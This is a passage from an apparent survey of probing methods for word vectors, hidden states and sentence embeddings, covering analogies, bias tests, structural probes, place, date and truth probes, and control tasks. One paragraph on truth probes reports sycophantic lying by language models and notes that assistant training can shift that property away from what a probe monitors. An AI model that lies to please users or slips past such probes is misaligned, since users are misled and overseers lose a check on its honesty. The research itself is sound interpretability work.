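The sum is (5.0, 0.0). Its cosine with "king" is 0.997 and with "queen" 0.992, so the nearest word is still "king", because the step from "man" to "woman" is too short to move the sum far from where it began. Once "king" is excluded, "queen" is the nearest word and the answer counts as correct. The step did point towards "queen", but "queen" might have been chosen without it, as the closest neighbour of "king".

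In 2016 Tal Linzen observed that one can often find the right answer to an analogy question by taking the word closest to the starting word and ignoring the other two, as Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) recount in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*. This works especially well on grammatical questions, since "walking" is bound to be near "walk". Anna Rogers, Aleksandr Drozd and Bofang Li examined the problems at length in 2017 and concluded that one cannot tell from a good score whether the vectors capture a specific property.

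The rule also distorted the debate on social bias. People cited analogies of the form "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" as evidence that the vectors were sexist. Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot pointed out in 2020 that the program could not have answered "doctor", because the rule excluded it. Without the rule, the program answers "doctor", as in the subtitle of their paper, *Man is to Doctor as Woman is to Doctor*.

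There is still evidence that the directions exist. The derivation from word counts gives a reason for them, and Karkada and colleagues found a shared direction when they compared many pairs of words at once. High scores on the analogy test are only weak evidence, because a method that made no use of the direction would get many of the same answers. The test can also miss a property that is present in the vectors. Sommerauer and Fokkens point out that an analogy works only if a property shifts every word by about the same amount, and there is no particular reason to expect this of wooden things and plastic things.

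### Lines between opposites

A more direct method is to choose a property, draw a line for it through the space, and see where words fall on it. Gabriel Grand and colleagues named this semantic projection in a 2022 paper. It requires a few "seed" words for each end. For danger, they used "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at one end, with "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at the other. One subtracts the vector of each word at one end from that of each word at the other, and averages the differences to get a line d. The position of any word a along the line is

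(a·d) / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d.

For size, again with two invented numbers per word, suppose "large" − "small" is (4.2, 2.6) and "huge" − "tiny" is (3.8, 3.4). Their average is d = (4, 3), which has length 5. If "mouse" is (0, 1), its position on the line along d is (0×4 + 1×3)/5 = 0.6. "Dog" at (2, 1) is at 2.2, "elephant" at (5, 2) is at 5.2, and "ant" at (3, 0) is at 2.4, which wrongly places the ant between the dog and the elephant. Four of the six pairs of animals are in the right order, so the pairwise accuracy is 67%. Random positions would average 50%.

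Grand and colleagues collected human ratings for nine categories, including animals, clothes, sports, cities and first names, on properties such as size, danger, cost and gender. They found that the lines recovered human judgments across many combinations of category and property, even though the vectors were learned only from nearby words. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) re-ran the method on the same data and GloVe vectors and got an average pairwise accuracy of 64%, compared with 58% for ranking words by how common they are. Accuracy varied widely, and was highest for the gender of first names (87%) and of professions (85%) and the danger of kinds of weather (79%). It was no better than chance for the speed of sports (46%), the cost of living in US states (46%) and the intelligence of animals (48%).

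They proposed a correction that uses human ratings for some of the words to adjust the line. The adjusted line f minimises

α × Σ (w·f − c·y − b)² + (1 − α) × (1 − cos(d, f))

where w is the vector of a rated word, y its rating, and c and b are constants that put positions and ratings on one scale. The first part pulls the line towards the ratings, the second keeps it near the seed line d, and α sets the balance. They also added the seed words themselves to the list of rated words, with extreme ratings. Here is the outcome for thirteen animals that had no part in the fitting, each with its rank from smallest to largest:

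| Animal | People | Seed line | Adjusted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| ant | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| butterfly | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| goldfish | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| hamster | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| chipmunk | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| bird | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| crow | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| dog | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| monkey | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| seal | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| mammoth | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| whale | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The thirteen animals form 78 pairs. The seed line orders 49 of them (63%) as people do, and the adjusted line orders 64 (82%). The seed line correctly places whales and mammoths among the big animals, but it ranks the ant as bigger than the seal and the monkey as smaller than the butterfly. The mammoth's position may be partly due to the adjective "mammoth", which means huge.

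With GloVe, the adjustment raised average accuracy over all the properties from 64% to 80%. Accuracy rose by 27 points where the seed line had been least accurate and by less than 2 where it had been most accurate. On two properties of style, a word's formality and complexity, the GloVe seed lines were already 73–74% accurate, and the adjusted lines did slightly worse.

Lines fitted to human ratings alone, without seed words to tie them to the property, did poorly, with an accuracy of 54%. A GloVe vector has 300 numbers and most categories had only about 50 words, so one can nearly always find a line that matches any set of ratings. When Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words, making them meaningless, they still got a perfect fit every time.

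The seed line measures what a person can read from the vectors using only a handful of opposites. For animal intelligence, it recovers nothing. The corrected line reaches 79% on the same property, so the information is recoverable and fairly simply organised, but finding it required human ratings of many animals.

### Associations and social bias

Human ratings are a doubtful measure of prejudice, since the raters may share it. In 2019, Austin Kozlowski and colleagues drew lines in the vector space for wealth, gender, race and morality. They found that sports such as golf and boxing, and music such as opera and rap, fell along these lines in the order of common stereotypes. To study such associations, researchers need something other than a correct answer to compare the vectors with. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used a comparison from psychology in 2017.

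The Implicit Association Test measures how fast people sort words into paired groups. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction time with the cosine. It takes two sets of target words, X (flowers) and Y (insects), and two sets of attribute words, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant). For each target word w,

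s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

so s(w) is positive if the word leans towards the pleasant set. The effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose s is 0.15 for "rose", 0.01 for "tulip", 0.02 for "moth" and −0.10 for "wasp". The averages are 0.08 and −0.04, their difference is 0.12, the standard deviation of the four numbers is 0.089, and d is about 1.35. With two sets of equal size, d can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only when all the words within each set have the same score. To judge whether a result could be luck, one splits all the target words into two equal halves at random and counts how often the difference is larger. Four words can be split in only six ways, which is too few to rule out luck. The real test used 25 flowers and 25 insects.

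In GloVe vectors trained on web text, the words for flowers were closer to pleasant words than the words for insects were (effect size d = 1.50). First names typical of European Americans were also closer to pleasant words than names typical of African Americans (1.41). Men's names were closer to words for career and women's names to words for family (1.81). Every association had the same direction as in the psychological studies that Caliskan and colleagues set out to replicate. They warned against comparing their effect sizes with those from the psychological studies, because their test's subjects are words rather than people.

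The result depends on which words the researchers choose. A list of 25 flowers is uncontroversial, but researchers could choose many different sets of eight words for "career". Maria Antoniak and David Mimno criticised the hand-made word lists of such studies in 2021, and Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues argued in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

Comparisons of word vectors with real-world data are harder to skew. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations by how much closer each lay to words for women than to words for men, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. In 2018, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared census data with present-day vectors trained on news text and with vectors trained on American text from successive decades of the twentieth century. In the present-day vectors, the share of women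 in an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in its gender score. In the historical vectors, the average gender score of occupations shifted over the decades along with women's share of the jobs.

A gender direction in word vectors is therefore fully readable, because a person can say what it stands for and correctly predict where occupations that weren't used to find it will fall along it. It is less certain what the direction measures. People write about nurses as women partly because most nurses are women and partly out of habit, and the vectors combine both influences. The direction also doesn't show whether a system that uses the vectors will treat anyone differently. Testing that requires an experiment that removes the direction and checks how the output changes.

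### Which properties are there to read

Sommerauer and Fokkens proposed that text reflects how things act in the world, which could explain why gender is easy to read from word vectors and the intelligence of animals is hard. Writers mention that tigers kill and that pans are for cooking, because these facts matter to the story, but they rarely mention that bananas are yellow. To test this, Sommerauer and Fokkens collected words for things that have a property and things that lack it, and trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups by their word2vec vectors. For comparison, they also labelled words by whether their vectors were near the average for things with the property, a method that can only detect general similarity.

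Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of positive examples that the classifier finds. Its maximum is 1. Because the score rises with the proportion of positive examples in the data, the table also gives the score for always answering yes, calculated from the counts.

| Property | Have it / lack it | Always "yes" | Nearness | Linear classifier |
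|---|---|---|---|---|
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| is used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| is dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| is red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| is yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The scores for red and yellow are barely above what a classifier would get by always answering yes, as Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted. The score for wood is higher, but they point out that most of the things not made of wood were animals and food, so a classifier could succeed by recognising furniture. Danger scored 0.88, but its lead over always answering yes is smaller than that number suggests. Individual cases are better evidence that the vectors capture danger. The classifiers marked the rhinoceros as dangerous and the giraffe and zebra as harmless, and they recognised cocaine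 as dangerous although most of the positive examples were weapons. The neural network classifier also marked "imitation pistol" and "screwdriver" as harmless. The method based on nearness between vectors found no dangerous animals.

A broader survey, *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021), uses ratings that the neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published in 2016. People scored 535 words from 0 to 6 on 65 features of experience that correspond to known systems in the brain, such as colour, loudness, pain, social contact and time. "Dog" scores 5.4 for vision and 0.4 for cognition, while "love" scores 0.8 and 4.5. Chersoni, Santus and colleagues trained a regression to predict these 65 scores from a word's embedding, testing it on each word after training it on the others.

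They tried ten kinds of embedding. The correlation between predicted and actual scores for each feature averaged 0.69 with GloVe, 0.77 with the best embedding, and −0.01 with random vectors. They also tried to identify each word from its predicted scores. Among all 534 words in the test, the right one was closest to the prediction 18% of the time with GloVe and 30% with the best embedding. It was among the ten closest 58% of the time with GloVe and 76% with the best embedding, compared with 1% for random vectors.

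Features of thought, cause and social life were predicted best, and features of space and time worst. Most sensory features were predicted less well than social ones, though taste was a clear exception. Results also varied widely within a sense. Loudness, music and speech were easy to predict, and fast movement was easier than slow. Negative emotions were easier than positive ones, possibly because people express bad moods more often online. The embeddings hardly distinguished "bright" from "dark". Opposites like these appear in the same sentences about the same things, which would explain the difficulty and may also explain why some lines in semantic projection worked less well.

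Binder's colour feature was among the visual features that Chersoni and colleagues predicted best. This doesn't contradict Sommerauer and Fokkens, because the two studies tested different things. Binder's feature is whether something *has* a characteristic colour. Bananas and blood do, and ideas and meetings don't, which follows from the kind of thing each one is. Sommerauer and Fokkens's classifiers could not find which colour a thing has. The pattern seems to hold for other properties. Word vectors are good at capturing what kind of thing something is, and what people do with it or feel about it. They are much worse at capturing where one member of a kind falls on a physical scale, as the ranking of the ant above the seal illustrates.

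Chersoni and colleagues also found that prediction quality varied with the kind of word. Their predictions were best for words that name mental entities, good for living things and events, and worst for physical or abstract properties.

Two of the ten embeddings came from language models, ELMo and BERT. The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences to get one vector per word. BERT was the best of the ten at identifying words, but it had the same strengths and gaps as the older embeddings. Chersoni and colleagues suspect that such models add the ability to track how a word's meaning changes from one sentence to the next, which averaging removes.

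## Probing hidden states with trained classifiers

Researchers study what a single sentence adds to a word's representation by using individual hidden states instead of an average. They train classifiers, called probes, to predict a chosen property of a word or passage from those hidden states. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained probes on the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. Barez and colleagues write that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in hidden states. Researchers have argued ever since about what such a catalogue proves.

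### From labelled examples to a score

Suppose the question is whether a language model's hidden states distinguish nouns from verbs. Researchers take sentences in which people have labelled every word, run them through the model without changing its weights, and save the hidden state at each word from one layer. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the word is a noun. If h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w = (1.2, 0.4, 0.3) and b = −0.2, then w·h is 0.8, adding b gives 0.6, and p is 0.65. Training adjusts w and b to make the sum of −log(probability given to the correct label) over all training words as small as possible.

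The weights w define a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far the hidden state lies along it. With 45 grammatical labels instead of two, the probe has one row of weights per label and picks the label with the highest score. For a quantity such as latitude, the probe is a linear regression.

A hidden state may have 4,000 numbers, and with few examples a probe with that many weights can fit any labels, just as Erk and Apidianaki's lines fitted shuffled ratings. Researchers therefore set aside part of the data, often a fifth, and report only the accuracy on that part. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict the locations of places and kept all the buildings of one complex on the same side of the split. Otherwise a probe could have located one building by memorizing the location of its neighbour.

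### Grammar as distance

In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the chef has no food, although the words "the store was out of food" appear in that order. Linguists represent this with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. "Was" is one link away from "chef" and four links away from "store", through "chef", "ran" and "to". John Hewitt uses the sentence in his blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* to explain why a language model might benefit from tracking grammar, since the right continuation depends on who was out of food.

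A classifier that labels one word at a time cannot test for a whole tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, instead tested whether distances between hidden states match distances in the tree. Their probe is a matrix B that converts each hidden state into a shorter or equally long vector. The predicted distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

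which is the squared length of the difference between the two converted vectors. Training chooses B to minimise

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) × Σ over i, j of | links between i and j − d(i, j) |

where n is the number of words in the sentence. The same B has to work for every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice. The reason is that squared distances can match the distances in a tree exactly. If "chef" is at (0, 0, 0, 0), "ran" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "store" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "was" at (0, 0, 0, 1), each link has its own coordinate. The squared distance from "store" to "was" is then 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and from "chef" to "was" it is 1, the same as the number of links between them in the tree. Ordinary distances can't match this tree. "Chef" has links to "the", "ran" and "was", so these three words would have to lie at distance 1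 from "chef" and 2 from one another. Two of them can do so only if they are on exactly opposite sides of "chef", and the third can't be opposite both.

A program recovers a tree from the predicted distances by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. A second probe of the same kind uses the squared length of each word's converted vector to predict the word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root, and in each link the deeper word is the dependent.

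Hewitt and Manning trained the probes on newspaper sentences that people had parsed, and tested them on others:

| Vectors | Links right | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| No vectors, each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same, passed through an untrained network | 59.8% | 64.4% |
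| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The most important baseline, in the fourth row, is a network of the same kind as ELMo's first layer but with random, untrained weights. Such a network still mixes information about nearby words into each vector, and the probe got 59.8% of the links right from that alone. The part of BERT-large's score attributable to training is therefore closer to 23 points than to 82, which is still a large gain. The probe also needed only a small part of the hidden state, since increasing the number of rows in B beyond 64 or 128 brought no improvement, although ELMo's and BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers.

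*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a traditional parser of the same small size, and the parser got more links right in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 percentage points in English. Hewitt and Manning had expected a deep neural network to beat their probe, which tested the much stricter hypothesis that one distance measure, fixed across all sentences, encodes the tree. The structural probe's accuracy is evidence about that geometry, but only a lower limit on how much grammar one can extract.

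*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it unclear whether structural probes identify abstract syntax or depend on other statistical cues. Words that depend on one another are often close together and related in meaning, so a distance measure might rely on those regularities. The method is still in use, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a 64-row structural probe on each layer and compares the learned distances across grammatical constructions.

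### Places and dates

A sentence's grammar is in principle present in the sentence, but the word "Lyon" doesn't indicate where the city is. A probe that predicts the city's location from a hidden state must use information that the model learned in training or that the probe learned from its own examples.

Early results were modest. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities and scored them by error reduction, which is 1 − (probe's error / error of a probe trained on shuffled locations). If the probe's error is 600 km and the shuffled probe's is 2,000 km, the score is 0.7. Gurnee and Tegmark report that the study concluded the models held limited geographic information, and they suspect this was because its largest model had only 345 million parameters (weights).

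Gurnee and Tegmark used the Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion. They ran names of places, people and works through each model, saved the hidden state at the last piece of each name, and fitted a ridge regression. This is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

A has one row per name, which holds its hidden state, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a method that always guesses the average. These are the results for names outside the training set, from a layer 60% of the way up the 70-billion-parameter model:

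| Names | Number | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (year of release) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

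The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, hardly did better than the linear one. It should have had a clear advantage if the model encoded place and date nonlinearly. The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little or no difference, but putting ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of the name made the predictions worse.

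A high R² does not prove that the model contains a map. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the possibility that the hidden state only records which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could then give the "France" direction a weight of 46 and the "Kenya" direction a weight of 0, which would produce roughly the right latitude for every place in either country. The probe would have learned the geography from its training labels rather than extracted it from the model.

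Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one whole country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place in that country, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this error averaged 0.071 when the country was in the training data and 0.164 when it was not. The probes put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They admit that other groupings that cross national borders could produce the same result. For historical figures, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 when they left out a century, so the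 objection is much weaker for dates.

### True and false statements

A probe for truth would be more useful than a probe for latitude because one could use it to check a model's claims. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to predict whether a statement is true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that these classifiers fail in basic ways, such as on statements containing the word "not".

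A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" could learn to detect truth or the association between the city and the country, because both separate the two groups. A probe that detects association will wrongly label "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. It will get nearly every negated sentence wrong, which is much worse than guessing.

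Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their data to separate truth from such substitutes. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or opposite versions. The negated versions separate truth from plausibility. The truth of plain statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. The researchers read the hidden state at the full stop, where earlier experiments had suggested that the model stores information about the whole sentence.

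In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller than" sentences correctly labelled more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations. The two topics share hardly any wording, so this is strong evidence for a direction more general than either one. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets, so the direction does not simply represent plausibility.

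*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well classifiers could do from wording alone, training them on short runs of words with no access to the model. On the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish, wording alone scored 0.49, and Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97. When the training data contained only "larger than" sentences and the test only "smaller than" sentences, wording alone scored 0.00, probably because true "larger than" sentences tend to begin with big numbers, and that rule is always wrong for the reversed comparison. The probes scored 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on the 70-billion one. The smaller model's probe had therefore learned something close to "the first number is bigger", while the larger model's probe was near chance. Marks and Tegmark needed both kinds of comparison in the training data to get a direction that worked on other topics.

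The layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 0 means the order is exactly reversed. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement, a difference that testing only on plain statements would not have revealed.

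Most of these statements are encyclopaedic, but lies are often about other things. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of truth. Each probe transferred well to the other four types but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists despite the poor transfer from narrow datasets. Sycophantic lying matched the other types more closely in the base models, which are trained only to predict text, than in the chat models made from them by further training. This is a problem for using probes as monitors, because the training that turns a model into an assistant can move the property away from the direction a probe measures.

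Even perfect transfer would not show what the direction represents. Marks and Tegmark note that they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they can't tell whether it represents "true", "commonly believed" or "verifiable". A probe learns whatever distinguishes the labelled examples, which may not be the property the researchers named it after.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a more basic worry. As long as a hidden state preserves its input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. A probe that labels parts of speech correctly might therefore have learned English grammar during its own training and used the hidden state only to identify each word.

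Their test is a task that has nothing to do with language. For each word in the vocabulary, a random draw picks one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, and the word keeps that label in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as a past-tense verb and "the" always as a number. No understanding of grammar helps with this. The probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its hidden state and remembering the label it had in training, so its accuracy measures how much it can memorise. The selectivity of a probe is

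selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

Hewitt and Liang computed selectivity for probes on the first layer of ELMo. The linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words.

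| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A probe of rank 10 first reduces the hidden state to ten numbers. Smaller probes were almost as accurate on the real task, so the usual sizes were far larger than necessary. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

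Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier studies had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer keeps each word's identity more accessible, and that the probe uses it.

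That comparison exposes a weakness in the control. Accuracy on the random task depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the hidden state reveals the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after testing a method that extracts the property by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on the random task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. If the probe alone were responsible for success on the random task, it should succeed with any representation. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't measure how much the probe has learned by itself.

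Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcuts they suspect a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted into a run without that reasoning. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

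### Information and effort

Keeping probes small seems sensible, but Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to it in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). Suppose that probing is meant to measure how much information a hidden state h contains about a property T. Information theory defines this as

I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, measured in bits, and H(T | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. The network computes h from the text s by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the text can compute h as well. Knowing h can therefore never remove more uncertainty than knowing the text:

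I(T; h) ≤ I(T; s)

If different texts always give different hidden states, h also determines s, and the two quantities are equal. A hidden state of BERT then contains exactly as much information about the grammar of a sentence as the sentence itself, and so does the output of an untrained network that loses no information. On this view, a small probe only underestimates the information, and researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, although they would then learn very little about the network.

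The mathematics is correct, so any reply must argue that the amount of information is the wrong thing to measure. Simon's drawing and description also contained the same information, but one was easier to use. A trained network could be valuable because it turns text into a form from which the grammar is easy to extract. Accuracy is a poor measure of how easy the extraction is, because with enough examples a probe may be equally accurate on a convenient representation and an inconvenient one.

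Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a better measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident and correct prediction takes almost none. The total must also account for the probe itself. One way to do this is to send the labels in blocks. The sender encodes the first block without a probe. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode and decode the second. They train again on both blocks for the third, and so on.

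Here is an invented example with 800 words, each a noun or a verb. Without hidden states, every label costs one bit and the message is 800 bits long. The brackets give the probability that the probe assigns to each correct label:

| Words sent | Probe trained on | Bits with representation A | Bits with representation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 32 (0.80) | 86 (0.55) |
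| 201–400 | first 200 | 30 (0.90) | 124 (0.65) |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 30 (0.95) | 30 (0.95) |
| Total | | 192 | 340 |

By the end, the two probes predict equally well, so an accuracy test would show no difference. The message is much shorter with A because the probe learned the rule from far fewer examples. Voita and Titov describe the message length as a measure of both a probe's quality and the effort needed to achieve it, and they found that it gave more informative and more stable results than standard probes.

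The choice of probe still matters, because a property can be easy for one kind of probe to extract and hard for another. The best argument for linear probes is that a property they can extract easily is likely to be easy for the network's next layer to extract too. The network could therefore use the property, but it may not.

### From recoverable to used

A probe that predicts well on new examples shows that the property is recoverable from the hidden state. If the probe is also linear and beats controls suited to the task, the property is simply organised. Probing alone cannot show more than this, because it never changes anything in the network. In his blog post, Hewitt describes this as a proxy question. The experimenter asks whether a model learns some phenomenon, but the probe can only show whether the model encodes it in a form that this probe can extract. The experimenter also chooses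 the phenomenon, so a probe for latitude will never reveal that a network sorts places by some property nobody thought to label.

The direction a probe finds may differ from the one along which the network stores the property. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a two-dimensional example. Suppose truth lies along the first coordinate and an unrelated feature, with strength f, lies along the diagonal (1, 1). True statements are then at (1 + f, f) and false ones at (−1 + f, f), where f varies from one statement to the next. The first coordinate minus the second is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so training for accuracy will select the direction (1, −1). This direction classifies perfectly, but changing a statement from false to true moves the hidden state along (1, 0). Subtracting the average false state from the average true state gives (2, 0), which is the right direction,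 as long as f has the same average for true and false statements. In their experiments, probes built from such averages classified about as well as the others, but adding their directions to the hidden states usually changed the models' answers more.

A hidden state can also contain information that the network doesn't need for its task. In 2020, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks on tasks where a given linguistic property didn't help, and probes could still recover that property from the hidden states.

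## What a sentence embedding retains

Most of the probes described so far read the hidden state at one word, whereas a sentence embedding compresses a whole passage into a single vector. Search systems store these vectors in large databases, sometimes without the text they came from. Researchers have tested how much information about the passage the vector retains by training probes on it, rebuilding the text from it, and checking what a search engine can do with it.

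### Length, words and order

The simplest facts about a sentence are how long it is, which words it contains and what order they come in. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained a probe for each of these on Wikipedia sentences. They compared averages of word2vec vectors with vectors from an autoencoder, a network trained to turn a sentence into one vector and reproduce the sentence from that vector.

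The probe for length chose among eight ranges of sentence length, and always guessing the most common range would be right 20% of the time. With enough dimensions, the autoencoder's vectors let the probe choose correctly 82–87% of the time. Averages of word vectors gave 45–65%, even though averaging doesn't explicitly record the number of words. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the score, so the probe was not relying on words typical of long sentences. It could instead use the length of the average vector, which tends to shrink as words are added. If each word vector has length 1 and the vectors point in unrelated directions, the average of n of them has a length of about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four words and 0.2 for twenty-five.

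Averaging word vectors discards word order, yet a probe given the averaged vector and two of the sentence's words predicted which came first with 70% accuracy. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and trained the probe on the two words alone, accuracy fell by only about 3 points, so the probe had mostly learned which words tend to come early in English sentences. A probe given the autoencoder's vectors reached 91%, and removing those vectors lowered accuracy much more.

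Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, extended the method to ten tasks, with 100,000 training sentences for each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The networks in the last three columns share one design, which processes the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value of each hidden unit.

| What the probe must tell | Commonest answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Autoencoder | Trained to translate into French |
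|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (six ranges) | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 99.1 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 17.5 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of its main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 81.9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words changed places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 89.5 |
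| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 90.3 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 89.1 |
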